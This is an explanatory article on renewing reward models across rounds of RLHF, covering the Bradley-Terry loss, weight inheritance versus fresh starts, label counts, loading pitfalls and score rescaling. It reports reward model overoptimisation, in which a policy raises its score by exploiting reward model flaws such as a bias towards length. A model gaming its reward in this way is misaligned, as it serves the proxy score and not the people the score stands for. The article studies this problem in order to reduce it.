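# Reusing a Reward Model's Weights in the Next Round of Human Feedback, and How Much Preference Data This Saves

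## What a reward model learns and why it has to be renewed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which answers are better. It suits tasks such as summarising text or giving advice, where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. Training produces far more answers than people could judge, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on a limited number of judgements. The reward model then scores every answer, and developers train the policy, the model that writes the answers, to raise that score.

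The scores become less reliable as the policy changes, so developers collect new judgements and retrain the reward model. They can start from the previous reward model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or from the original language model, and the choice affects how much data they need.

### From a judgement to a score

Reward models learn from preference labels, each of which records a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 of these labels for summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, without having read the post. They then compared the two summaries and rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The labels are noisy. Two labelers agreed 72% of the time, and a majority vote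 of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still mostly collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labelers ranked between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but those pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it fitted the training pairs at the expense of new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step solved this. The number of comparisons in a dataset can therefore overstate how much human judgement it contains.

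The reward model has two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone is a language model, usually one that can already do the task, and it converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers. In an ordinary language model, a final layer turns such a list into probabilities for the next word. Developers replace that layer with the head, a small layer that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the score. Stiennon and colleagues started the head from random values, and *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes the same swap. Although the head is tiny next to the backbone, Stiennon and colleagues found that its initial values affected the result, as did the order of the data, so they trained between 3 and 10 copies with different random seeds and kept the best.

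Training also needs a rule that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It treats the difference between two scores as the logarithm of the odds that a person picks the first answer. Turning the odds into a probability gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

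where r is the score. Say answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. Then r(B) − r(A) is −0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the probability is 1/1.45, or about 0.69.

Training adjusts the weights so that the labels people actually gave become as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss on this pair is −log 0.69, about 0.37, if the labeler chose A, and −log 0.31, about 1.17, if the labeler chose B. The correction to the score gap is also stronger when the label contradicts the scores (0.69) than when it agrees with them (0.31). If 69 of 100 labelers chose A, these corrections would cancel and the gap would stay at 0.8. The method therefore still works when labelers disagree, because the share who choose A determines how large the gap should be.

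The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score does not change its result. Because of this, before training a policy, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. The same score from two reward models can therefore mean different things.

On held-out pairs, a good reward model gets close to the limit set by noise in the labels. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time, about as often as two of those labelers agreed with each other. Accuracy also depends on how strong the annotator's preference is. In *Llama 2*, the helpfulness reward model picked the annotator's preferred answer in 80.7% of pairs where the annotator had called it significantly better, and in 54.7% of pairs where the annotator saw almost no difference.

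### Why one reward model does not last

These accuracies hold for answers like the ones people labelled. Training moves the policy away from those answers and towards whatever scores well, including both good answers and ones the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as an example. If longer answers are always better among the labelled pairs, the reward model will learn that longer is better. The policy can then keep raising its score by writing answers longer than any in the labelled data, where the rule no longer holds. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model showed a similar bias. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

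Researchers call this reward model overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated it by training a series of policies against one fixed reward model, with progressively weaker limits on how far each policy could move, and asking labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

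Measuring the whole curve with human judges would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a gold reward model, a larger reward model that stands in for people in an experiment. Theirs had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs, on which they trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and called the square root of that distance d. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

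R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the early gain from optimising, and β measures how quickly that gain shrinks. The gold score peaks where log d equals α/β − 1 and then declines. Gao and colleagues expect the decline to come mainly from answers moving outside the range the labels cover, as in the length example.

One might hope to postpone the decline by buying more labels at the start. This works, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the distance over which optimisation can still pay grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many labels extend it by at most about 2.3 nats, the unit of KL divergence. They then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. For the smallest reward models, the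 square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, and a straight line only 57.1%. A plain logarithm did about as well (99.0%), so I'd

 trust the finding of slow growth more than the exact shape of the curve.

The proof assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance, without any knowledge of which answers are good, so it doesn't cover collecting labels on the new policy's own answers. A separate reason to collect these labels is that when a reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, the weights that fit the old answers best may not fit the new ones best. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore concludes that even unlimited labels on the old policy's answers may not lead to the best policy.

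Reports from working systems fit this account. *Llama 2* warns that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without exposure to the latest model's answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models that Meta improved in production. Its reward models correctly predicted about 55–60% of preferences in later batches of static chat data and 50–55% in interactive chat. Guessing would give 50%. A reward model whose training data included the December 2024 batch reached 74.2% on that batch's static chat and 66.9% on its interactive chat. The answers, the users and the standard of judgement may all have changed between batches, so the policy's movement may explain only part of the gap.

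A reward does not always become less reliable as a policy trains on it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct as the reward. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign of exploitation. However, the run was short, and questions with an answer key are a much easier setting than open-ended preferences.

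### One round

The usual remedy is to repeat the whole cycle. One round goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes two or more answers to each prompt in a set.
2. People label the pairs, and developers set some of the labels aside for testing. The *Llama 2* team held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch.
3. Developers choose starting weights and train the round's reward model on the labels.
4. They shift the scores so that a reference set of answers averages zero.
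5. They train the policy to raise the score, usually minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point in KL divergence.
6. The resulting policy writes the answers for the next round.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much renewing the reward model helps. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, then each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), for a total of d(α − β log d + β log k). The gain over a single round is βd log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, but Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

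Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran several rounds of RLHF. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. After one round, gold scores turned negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, they stayed positive at large distances. Improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The models are small and the judge is simulated, but the diminishing returns agree with the formula.

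Real projects are less orderly than the list. The *Llama 2* team collected labels weekly and trained five successive policies. Stiennon and colleagues had no fixed plan for which policies to sample from, and most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons came from policies that had not yet been trained against a reward model. The standard for judging answers can also change. Stiennon and colleagues worried that their labelers' criteria would drift, so they included the same kind of comparison in most batches as a check and found the results roughly constant. A preference shift is a change between rounds in either the answers or the standard used to judge them.

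### What "data requirements" can mean

Once there are several rounds, a claim that some method "needs less data" is ambiguous. It can refer to the labels that people are paid to produce, to the labels that pass through training in a round, or to the old labels that developers must keep in storage. Stiennon and colleagues' project shows how far these come apart. They trained reward models in four stages, each time on all the labels collected so far. Adding up the label counts they published gives:

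| Stage | New labels bought | Labels passed through training | Old labels needed from storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0 |
| 2 | 31,124 | 41,914 | 10,790 |
| 3 | 5,231 | 47,145 | 41,914 |
| 4 | 17,564 | 64,709 | 47,145 |
| Total | 64,709 | 164,558 | – |

The table counts one training run per stage. The actual number of runs was higher because the team trained some stages at two model sizes and tried several seeds.

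If each stage had trained only on its new labels, the total number of labels processed in training would have fallen from 164,558 to 64,709, a cut of 61%. The team would still have paid for the same number of labels. Only an experiment that varies the number of new labels can show whether it could have bought fewer.

Collecting labels takes people's time, while training on them takes computation. Stiennon and colleagues' training set took thousands of labeler hours. A single pass over their final dataset meant processing about 129,000 summaries, compared with the million that the policy generated during its own training. But the computation saved by training only on new labels grows with the number of rounds. If every round adds an equal batch, training on all the labels collected so far means processing 10 batches in total over four rounds and 55 over ten, while training only on the new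 ones means processing 4 and 10.

Extra passes over the same data are also a poor substitute for extra labels. Gao and colleagues compared four passes over a small dataset with one pass over a dataset four times as large. The repeated passes did not change the gold score, and the larger dataset did substantially better.

Storage is usually cheap, but keeping labels means keeping the prompts and answers they refer to. Ouyang and colleagues' prompts came largely from customers, and the team had to filter personal information out of the training set. A developer who is not allowed to keep such text cannot train on all the earlier data in later rounds, however much compute is available. Training only on new labels avoids the need to keep old text, but checking whether the new reward model still predicts earlier preferences requires at least a held-out sample of the old data.

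## Choosing the starting weights and the training data for a new round

When a new batch of labels arrives, developers have to choose which weights the next reward model will start from and which labels it will train on. Words like "retrain" and "update" blur the two choices together, but either starting point can go with either set of labels:

| | New labels only | All labels so far |
|---|---|---|
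| Fresh start: base language model with a new head | Little computation. The reward model learns nothing from earlier rounds, so its accuracy depends on one batch. | Computation grows every round, and developers must keep all the old text. Labels on outdated answers can swamp the new ones. |
| Weight inheritance: the previous reward model | Little computation and no need for old text. Earlier preferences survive only in the weights, where new training can overwrite them. | As much computation as a fresh start on all labels. The oldest labels go through training again every round, which risks overfitting. |

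Starting afresh each round and training on all the labels collected so far is the cautious choice. Each reward model is trained in a single pass over the shuffled data, so if training goes badly in one round, the next reward model doesn't start from the damaged weights. The drawbacks are the extra computation and the age of the data. If every round adds the same number of labels, then by the fifth round four in five labels are for answers collected in earlier rounds. If the standard of judgement has changed since then, those labels pull the scores back towards the old standard.

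With inheritance on new labels, the reward model can forget what it learned in round 1, because the four later rounds of training may not reinforce it. It can also keep its mistakes. Suppose an early reward model overrates long answers, and the policy learns to make all its answers long. A pair from that policy then contains two long answers, and because the loss depends only on the difference between their scores, the pair does little to correct the bias. Comparing the policy's answers with answers from other sources helps. Stiennon and colleagues did this, using summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and the people who had written the posts.

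Inheriting the weights and training on all labels conflicts with the common practice of training on each label only once. By round 5, the reward model will have gone through the first batch five times. *Llama 2* reports making a single pass over the data because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments. Developers can also mix a sample of old labels into the new batch, an option called replay that falls between the two columns of the table.

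### Five rounds of 10,000 labels

Suppose a project buys 10,000 labels in each of five rounds. If it starts fresh each round and trains on all the labels collected so far, it trains on 10,000 labels in round 1, 20,000 in round 2 and so on, up to 50,000 in round 5.

| Option | Labels bought | Labels passed through training | What the fifth reward model has trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start, all labels | 50,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 labels, once each |
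| Fresh start, new labels | 50,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 labels, once each |
| Inheritance, new labels | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 labels, once each, one batch after another |
| Inheritance, all labels | 50,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 labels, between one and five times each |

As in Stiennon and colleagues' four stages, leaving out the old labels reduces the amount of training data, here by two-thirds, but not the number of labels people have to provide.

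In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), labelers took about 1.8 minutes per comparison on the simplest task. At that rate, labeling 50,000 comparisons takes about 1,500 hours, however developers train the reward model.

Inheritance saves a modest amount of computation. The 100,000 comparisons it avoids contain 200,000 summaries, and Wu and colleagues' policies wrote up to 200,000 summaries in a single training run. Over five rounds, the reward model would therefore avoid processing about a fifth as many summaries as the policy writes. The saving is probably a smaller share of total computation, because policy training has to generate each summary, score it and learn from it.

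Inheriting weights can save labels when the alternative is a fresh start on new labels alone. A developer who must delete each batch after using it would have to buy 50,000 new labels in the fifth round to train that round's reward model on 50,000 labels from a fresh start. Matching the all-labels plan in every round would mean buying 150,000 labels over the five rounds. If the inherited weights kept everything useful from the earlier batches, 50,000 in total would be enough.

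That saving of 100,000 labels, or 3,000 hours at Wu and colleagues' rate, is an upper limit for this example. Training on new labels will probably overwrite some of what the reward model learned before. Labels on the current policy's answers are also likely to be more useful than labels on old ones, so the developer who starts fresh might need fewer than 150,000. The same reasoning applies to a team that never had the old labels, such as one that downloaded a reward model trained by someone else.

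### Why early projects started afresh

The well-documented early projects mostly retrained the reward model from scratch on all the labels collected so far. In 2019 this was partly because there were so few labels. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Their labelers picked the best of four answers. For the summarisation tasks, the researchers collected up to 60,000 labels per model while the policy was training. Halfway through that training, they had three-quarters of the labels they planned to add after the initial batch.

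"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" trained the reward model once before the policy started training and 19 more times as labels came in. Each time, the reward model started from the original language model with a new random head and made one pass over all the labels collected so far. The paper also rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's answers, which kept the size of the rewards consistent from one reward model to the next.

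Ziegler and colleagues argued that developers will always have enough compute to retrain from scratch on everything, because human data is expensive and there will never be much of it. Whether that holds depends on how often developers retrain. If the initial batch was small, the 20 training runs in Ziegler and colleagues' work covered about 30,000 labels each on average, or 600,000 in total. With four summaries per label, the reward model processed about 2.4 million summaries, slightly more than the 2 million that the policy wrote. Policy training still took more computation because it made four passes over each summary, but the reward model's share wasn't negligible. The argument is much stronger for four or five large batches than for 20 small updates.

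The team planned to switch to large batches, mainly because collecting labels during policy training had made the software complicated and the experiments hard to debug, and because they often discovered drops in label quality only after a run had finished. Stiennon and colleagues made the switch the following year.

Ziegler and colleagues also had a reason for not starting the reward model from the current policy. They had tried using one network as both the policy and the reward model, hoping that training the policy would strengthen the reward model. But with at most 60,000 labels and 2 million policy episodes, they couldn't keep the network performing well in both roles without making many passes over the labels and overfitting to them.

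Anthropic followed a similar procedure on a larger scale. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their chat models roughly weekly for about five weeks. In every iteration, they mixed the new batch of data with the existing data and trained new reward models. They called this procedure "online", a word that might suggest continued training of one reward model, and pointed out that their use of it differs from the usual meaning.

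Before using any labels for the task, though, they trained their language models on a large, cheap set of comparisons such as forum votes, a step called preference pretraining. A fresh start from such a model already includes some general knowledge of preferences, so inheriting the previous round's weights can add less than it would over a plain language model.

The five weeks added 22,000 helpfulness labels to the 96,000 that Bai and colleagues already had. If the labels arrived in equal weekly batches and the team retrained after each one, they processed about 546,000 helpfulness labels for each reward model size. Training only on the new labels would have required processing 22,000, about 25 times fewer. Inheriting weights saves the most computation when a project has a large archive and makes frequent small additions. A fresh start on the new labels alone would also work worst in that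 situation, since each weekly batch here held only about 4,400.

By 2023, labels were no longer scarce at the largest companies. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for *Llama 2*, more than 20 times as many as Ziegler and colleagues had used for any one model. Meta still trained its final helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness labels, plus an equal amount of data from its safety labels and public datasets. It had used the public datasets to get started before its own labels came in, and it kept them because they did no measurable harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. Accuracy was still rising as Meta added data, so starting over on recent labels alone would probably have produced a weaker reward model.

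The starting weights also differed. The *Llama 2* team started its reward models from chat model checkpoints so that they would have the same knowledge as the models they scored. If a chat model has learned facts that its reward model hasn't, the reward model can't distinguish a correct answer from a plausible invention, and training may then reward the invention. This is a reason not to reuse the previous reward model's weights when the policy has moved to a newer, more knowledgeable language model, because those weights would carry the old preferences forward but their factual knowledge would be out of date. This matters less when every round's policy comes from the same base model, since a few thousand preference labels teach few new facts.

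### What old labels add to new ones

Developers tested alternatives in only a few of these projects. The best evidence on the choice of labels comes from an experiment by Bai and colleagues. Their updated chat models had beaten the earlier ones, but the updated models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To remove these advantages, the researchers trained two reward models on datasets of equal size. One dataset contained about 44,000 labels on answers from the project's first model. The other contained about 15,000 of those labels, 15,000 on answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and 15,000 on answers from policies trained with RLHF. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data.

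Replacing two-thirds of the oldest labels with newer ones helped when the total number of labels was held fixed. The experiment doesn't show that developers should drop the old labels altogether, because a third of the better dataset was old. It also doesn't separate the effect of newer answers from that of better labelling, because the group of crowdworkers changed during the project and Bai and colleagues thought its quality had probably improved.

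New labels may also be harder to learn from. Bai and colleagues' final reward model, trained on all the data, was right on 74% of held-out pairs from the first model, 70% from the middle stage and 67% from the RLHF policies. As answers improve, the differences between them get smaller. A reward model trained only on the latest batch gets few easy comparisons, in which one answer is plainly bad, but it still has to give bad answers low scores when the policy produces them.

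*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) directly compared old data, new data and a mixture of the two, but people made none of the labels. Each new pair had one answer from the updated policy and one from the policy before the update. The researchers counted the updated policy's answer as the better one and discarded pairs where the existing reward model strongly disagreed. The old data were pairs that the original reward model had labelled for the first policy update.

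Mixing the old and new data gave the best policy. With only the old data, the policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges chat answers, and 3.5 points lower on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder technical questions. With only the new data, the policy's scores fell less, but the reward model became slightly less accurate. Shi and colleagues suggest that the old data guarded against forgetting while the new data taught the reward model about better answers. That is plausible, but the original reward model produced the old labels, so they may have helped simply by keeping the new reward model close to the original. Human labels would not do this in the same way.

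*Llama 2* describes a similar problem with policies. The team trained its third RLHF policy only on answers sampled from the second, and the new policy became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. For later versions, the team added the best answers from all earlier policies. It credits this change with fixing the problem but published no figures. The result doesn't carry over directly to reward models, which score answers instead of writing them, but it shows that a model can improve overall while losing a skill that rarely appears in its latest training data.

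### Starting from an earlier reward model

Shi and colleagues also used starting weights that don't fully match either row of the first table. They began with a public 8-billion-parameter reward model that could already predict preferences fairly well. Their equations describe each new reward model as an update of the last one, but in practice they restarted from the public model each time to avoid overfitting, because the same prompts recurred in later iterations. When they ran the procedure a second time on the same dataset, they restarted both the policy and the reward model from their original weights.

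The second run still improved on the first, because the earlier models had produced better training data. The next reward model therefore learned the previous one's judgements from the labels, without reusing its weights. Machine labels are cheap to produce, but with human labels the next reward model gets that knowledge only if developers keep the labels and train on them again.

The concern about repeated prompts applies less to projects that collect new prompts each round, such as *Llama 2*, whose annotators wrote their own. Shi and colleagues didn't publish results comparing restarting with inheriting, so their choice to restart is a reasonable precaution, not evidence that inheriting would have failed. Wolf and colleagues likewise trained their reward models from an initial checkpoint with a randomly initialized head.

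Wu and colleagues tried inheritance with human labels. They were training models of up to 175 billion parameters to summarise whole novels. The policy summarised short passages, then combined those summaries into summaries of longer stretches, and so on up to the full book. They usually started fresh and trained for one pass over all the comparisons collected so far, and like Stiennon and colleagues, they often kept the best of several copies. In total, the project used about 100,000 human comparisons and labeler-written summaries.

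At some point they instead started a new reward model from the previous one's weights and trained it only on the comparisons collected since. This saved computation, but they could not tell whether the result was better or worse. They describe the trial in two sentences in an appendix, without giving the accuracy, number of labels or model size.

This is weak evidence that inheritance does no great harm. A large loss of accuracy would probably have been obvious, but variation between random seeds could easily have hidden a difference of a point or two. A simple comparison can also miss that a fresh start gives developers more varied copies to choose from. Each fresh copy has a different random head, while copies that inherit their weights all begin with the same head and differ mainly in the order of the data.

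The project's tasks also changed over time, which should have made inheritance on new labels riskier. Labelers first compared summaries of passages from the beginning of a book, and later compared summaries of other summaries. A reward model trained only on recent comparisons could have become worse at judging the original task. Under the normal procedure, the reward model didn't get significantly worse at it. When one of the later policies turned out worse than expected, Wu and colleagues checked whether the reward model was the cause, and found that its accuracy on the lower-level tasks was still comparable to that of reward models trained only on the earlier stage. They didn't publish the same check for the inherited reward model.

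The team also tried other ways of reusing weights. Labelers had highlighted mistakes in summaries, and the team trained a model on those highlights to use as a starting point for reward models, but this didn't help. It did help to copy the reward model's weights into the value function, a separate network that predicts how much reward the policy will get.

They were more cautious about starting each policy from the previous policy. Repeated training made its answers less varied, and at one point the policy strongly favoured summaries that opened with "X reflects". After that, they started every policy from the latest model trained on human-written summaries. The repeated phrase made the policy's fault easy to spot, but a reward model outputs only scores, so developers have to look for faults in a reused one by testing it on answers whose ranking they already know.

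## Carrying the weights over, step by step, and how it goes wrong

Reusing a reward model's weights takes little code. However, several mistakes can make the scores stop tracking preferences without producing an error message, so developers need to check their work as they go.

### Loading the old reward model

Developers first check that the saved reward model's architecture matches the one in the code that will load it. Both must have the same number of layers of the same sizes. Most software raises an error when weights have the wrong shape, so this kind of mismatch is easy to notice.

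A changed tokenizer is harder to spot. The tokenizer splits text into pieces (tokens) and gives each one a number, which the model uses to look up a vector. If number 812 stood for "good" in the old tokenizer and stands for "river" in the new one, the reward model will treat every "river" as "good", even though the shapes of the weights all match.

The format of the text matters too. Aouad and colleagues computed the score from the last token that wasn't padding, the filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long. If the new code adds an end marker that the old code left out, the score will come from a position that wasn't used for scoring in the earlier training.

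Once these match, developers load the whole backbone and decide whether to keep the old head or start with a new one. If the backbone outputs 4,096 numbers, the standard linear head described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has only 4,096 weights. But the previous round trained the backbone and head together, so that the head's weighted sum of those numbers tracks preferences. With a new random head, accuracy would drop to about 50%, and the first updates would adjust the backbone to suit random weights.

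Keeping the old head is the natural choice when the reward model still needs to give one score. A reset makes sense if the old head produced something else, such as separate ratings for accuracy and style. Developers can limit the disruption from a reset by first training only the new head, with the backbone frozen, and then training the whole model.

Before any training, the loaded model should reproduce the old model's scores on a few hundred stored answers, apart from rounding differences. This check catches a wrong tokenizer, a changed format or a missing head. Accuracy near 50% on pairs that the old model ranked well usually means the head is missing.

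### Optimiser, learning rate and number of passes

Developers train most reward models with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers keep two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (which give the direction and strength of each correction) and one of the squares of those gradients. Developers can load these averages from the previous round or reset them to zero.

Researchers who study repeated training usually reset the optimiser. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, reset Adam whenever their image classifiers received new data. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, reset the optimiser each time their language models moved to a new language, because a sudden change in the data can make training unstable. They also restarted the warm-up, a short period in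 which the learning rate rises from near zero. After a reset, Adam's first step changes almost every weight by about the full learning rate, based on a single batch, and a warm-up keeps that step small.

The old averages matter less if they fade quickly. A round of 10,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes about 156 steps. With Adam's default setting of 0.999 for the squared gradients, 86% of the old average would remain at the end of the round. With 0.95, the setting Ouyang and colleagues used, only 0.03% would. Keeping the averages can make sense if the new labels continue the old batch, but it means storing two extra numbers per weight, or about 64 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model at 32 bits each.

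Developers also need a high-precision copy of the weights during training. Aouad and colleagues used 16-bit weights but kept a 32-bit master copy. In the 16-bit format they used, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding would erase an update of 0.00001. A reward model saved in 16 bits can be a good starting point only if the training code converts it to 32 bits before making updates.

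Published learning rates give a rough range. Ouyang and colleagues started at 9 × 10⁻⁶, lowered the rate to a tenth of that by the end of training, and found that changing the rate by up to 50% made little difference. Aouad and colleagues found that rates from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ worked, and chose 10⁻⁵ after pilot runs. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) searched between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for each model they trained on comparisons.

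All of these runs trained new reward models from language models. With inherited weights, the learning rate also controls how far the reward model moves from the old one, so a high rate can erase knowledge the developers wanted to keep. Developers could sensibly try the previous round's rate and some lower ones, then compare the results on held-out labels from both old and new batches.

One pass over the labels is a reasonable default. The main evidence is from Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT, their instruction-following model, where several passes quickly overfitted the reward model and visibly worsened its loss on held-out data.

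The loss can reveal overfitting before accuracy does. Suppose a reward model ranks 72% of held-out pairs correctly, with a score gap of 0.8 on every pair. Its average loss is about 0.60. If further training stretches every gap to 4 without changing any ranking, accuracy stays at 72%, but the loss rises to 1.14 because the wrongly ranked pairs now have much larger gaps. Scoring every answer the same would give a loss of only 0.69.

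Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2*, a study of how to evaluate reward models, that training for more than one pass can help, so InstructGPT's result doesn't always hold. Developers can use held-out data to choose how long to train. Ahrabian and colleagues, for example, saved each model every 20 steps and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. Developers who inherit weights and train on all the labels should count passes across rounds.

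### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the reward model. A low-rank adapter keeps the original weights frozen and learns a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has far fewer parameters than the matrix it corrects. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 correction to it has 131,072, about 0.8% as many. Adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, often around 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³.

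Developers need to save the scoring head with the adapter. The base language model has no scoring head, so if the file contains only the adapter, the software will create a new head with random weights when it loads the model. The backbone will still contain what it learned about preferences, but the scores will be meaningless. In common training libraries, developers have to name the head as a layer to train and save.

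For the next round, a team can load the previous round's adapter and head and continue training both. The saved files stay small, so the team can keep every round's version and go back if one turns out badly. But all the rounds then share the adapter's limited capacity, and training on new preferences may overwrite what it learned from old ones.

Developers can also merge the old adapter into the base weights and train a new one on top. New adapters normally start with a correction of zero, so the scores don't change until training begins. The new adapter has its full capacity, but developers have to keep either the merged model or the whole chain of adapters. Full fine-tuning avoids the limit on capacity but needs much more memory and storage. An adapter's limited capacity may help when a batch contains only a few thousand labels, since it leaves less room to memorise them.

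### Putting the scores back on the same scale

A new reward model can rank answers as well as the old one and still train a very different policy. The reason is the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. With this penalty, the best possible policy has a simple formula, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives as

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(score / τ)

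where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy gives answers A and B equal probability, and τ is 0.5.

| Scores of A and B | Predicted chance that people prefer A | Best policy's probability of A | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.4 | 69% | 83% | 0.24 nats |
| 6.2 and 5.4 (5 added to both) | 69% | 83% | 0.24 nats |
| 2.4 and 0.8 (both doubled) | 83% | 96% | 0.53 nats |

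Adding 5 to both scores multiplies both terms by the same amount, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1. Doubling the scores has the same effect on the policy as halving the penalty τ. A developer who kept τ at 0.5 might conclude that the new reward model was easier to exploit, when the policy was only moving further. Raising τ to 1 would restore the original policy.

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the average score, so the average can drift from round to round. The loss does constrain the scale, because a larger gap between two scores means a more confident prediction. But once a reward model has fitted its training labels, it can keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps, and an inherited model starts with gaps that earlier rounds have already widened.

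To correct both, developers can score a fixed set of reference answers after every round, then subtract that set's mean from each raw score and divide by its standard deviation. If the new scores on the set have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1.6, an answer with a raw score of 2.3 gets (2.3 − 0.7)/1.6, or 1. The reference set should stay the same because using each new policy's answers instead would return the average to zero every round and hide any improvement.

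They can also choose a single multiplier that makes the predictions fit held-out labels. If a reward model gives A an 83% chance in pairs like the one above, but people choose A only 69% of the time, multiplying the scores by 0.5 fixes the mismatch. The gap between two scores can then still be read as the logarithm of the odds. Dividing by the standard deviation is simpler for reusing the previous round's penalty, but it can make the model's predicted probabilities more extreme than the labels justify.

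The average matters less, but it can still cause problems outside the formula. If unfinished answers receive a fixed score of −1, adding 5 to all the other scores makes that penalty much harsher. A value function from the previous round would also predict rewards 5 points too low until it adjusted.

Some training methods do part of this correction automatically. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt and standardises their rewards. In a group of two, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 become 1 and −1, as do scores of 2.4 and 0.8. But 0.81 and 0.79 also become 1 and −1, so a difference that may be noise gives the policy as strong a signal as a larger one. Developers using GRPO still need comparable raw scores to track progress between rounds.

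### Why a warm start can generalise worse

An inherited reward model may load correctly and fit its training labels, yet still do worse on new answers than one trained from a fresh start. Ash and Adams found this problem, the warm-start generalisation gap, in image classifiers. They trained some networks to fit half of a dataset, then continued training them on the full dataset. They trained other networks on the full dataset from random weights.

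The warm-started and randomly started networks fitted their training images equally well, but the warm-started ones were usually less accurate on new images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, an 18-layer network trained with Adam reached 78.0% from a random start and 74.4% from a warm start. On the harder CIFAR-100, the figures were 41.4% and 35.0%. The difference almost disappeared on SVHN, an easier set of house-number images (93.6% and 93.5%). When the images arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap widened as the dataset grew.

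Ash and Adams tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights also had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had largely lost what the warm start was meant to carry over.

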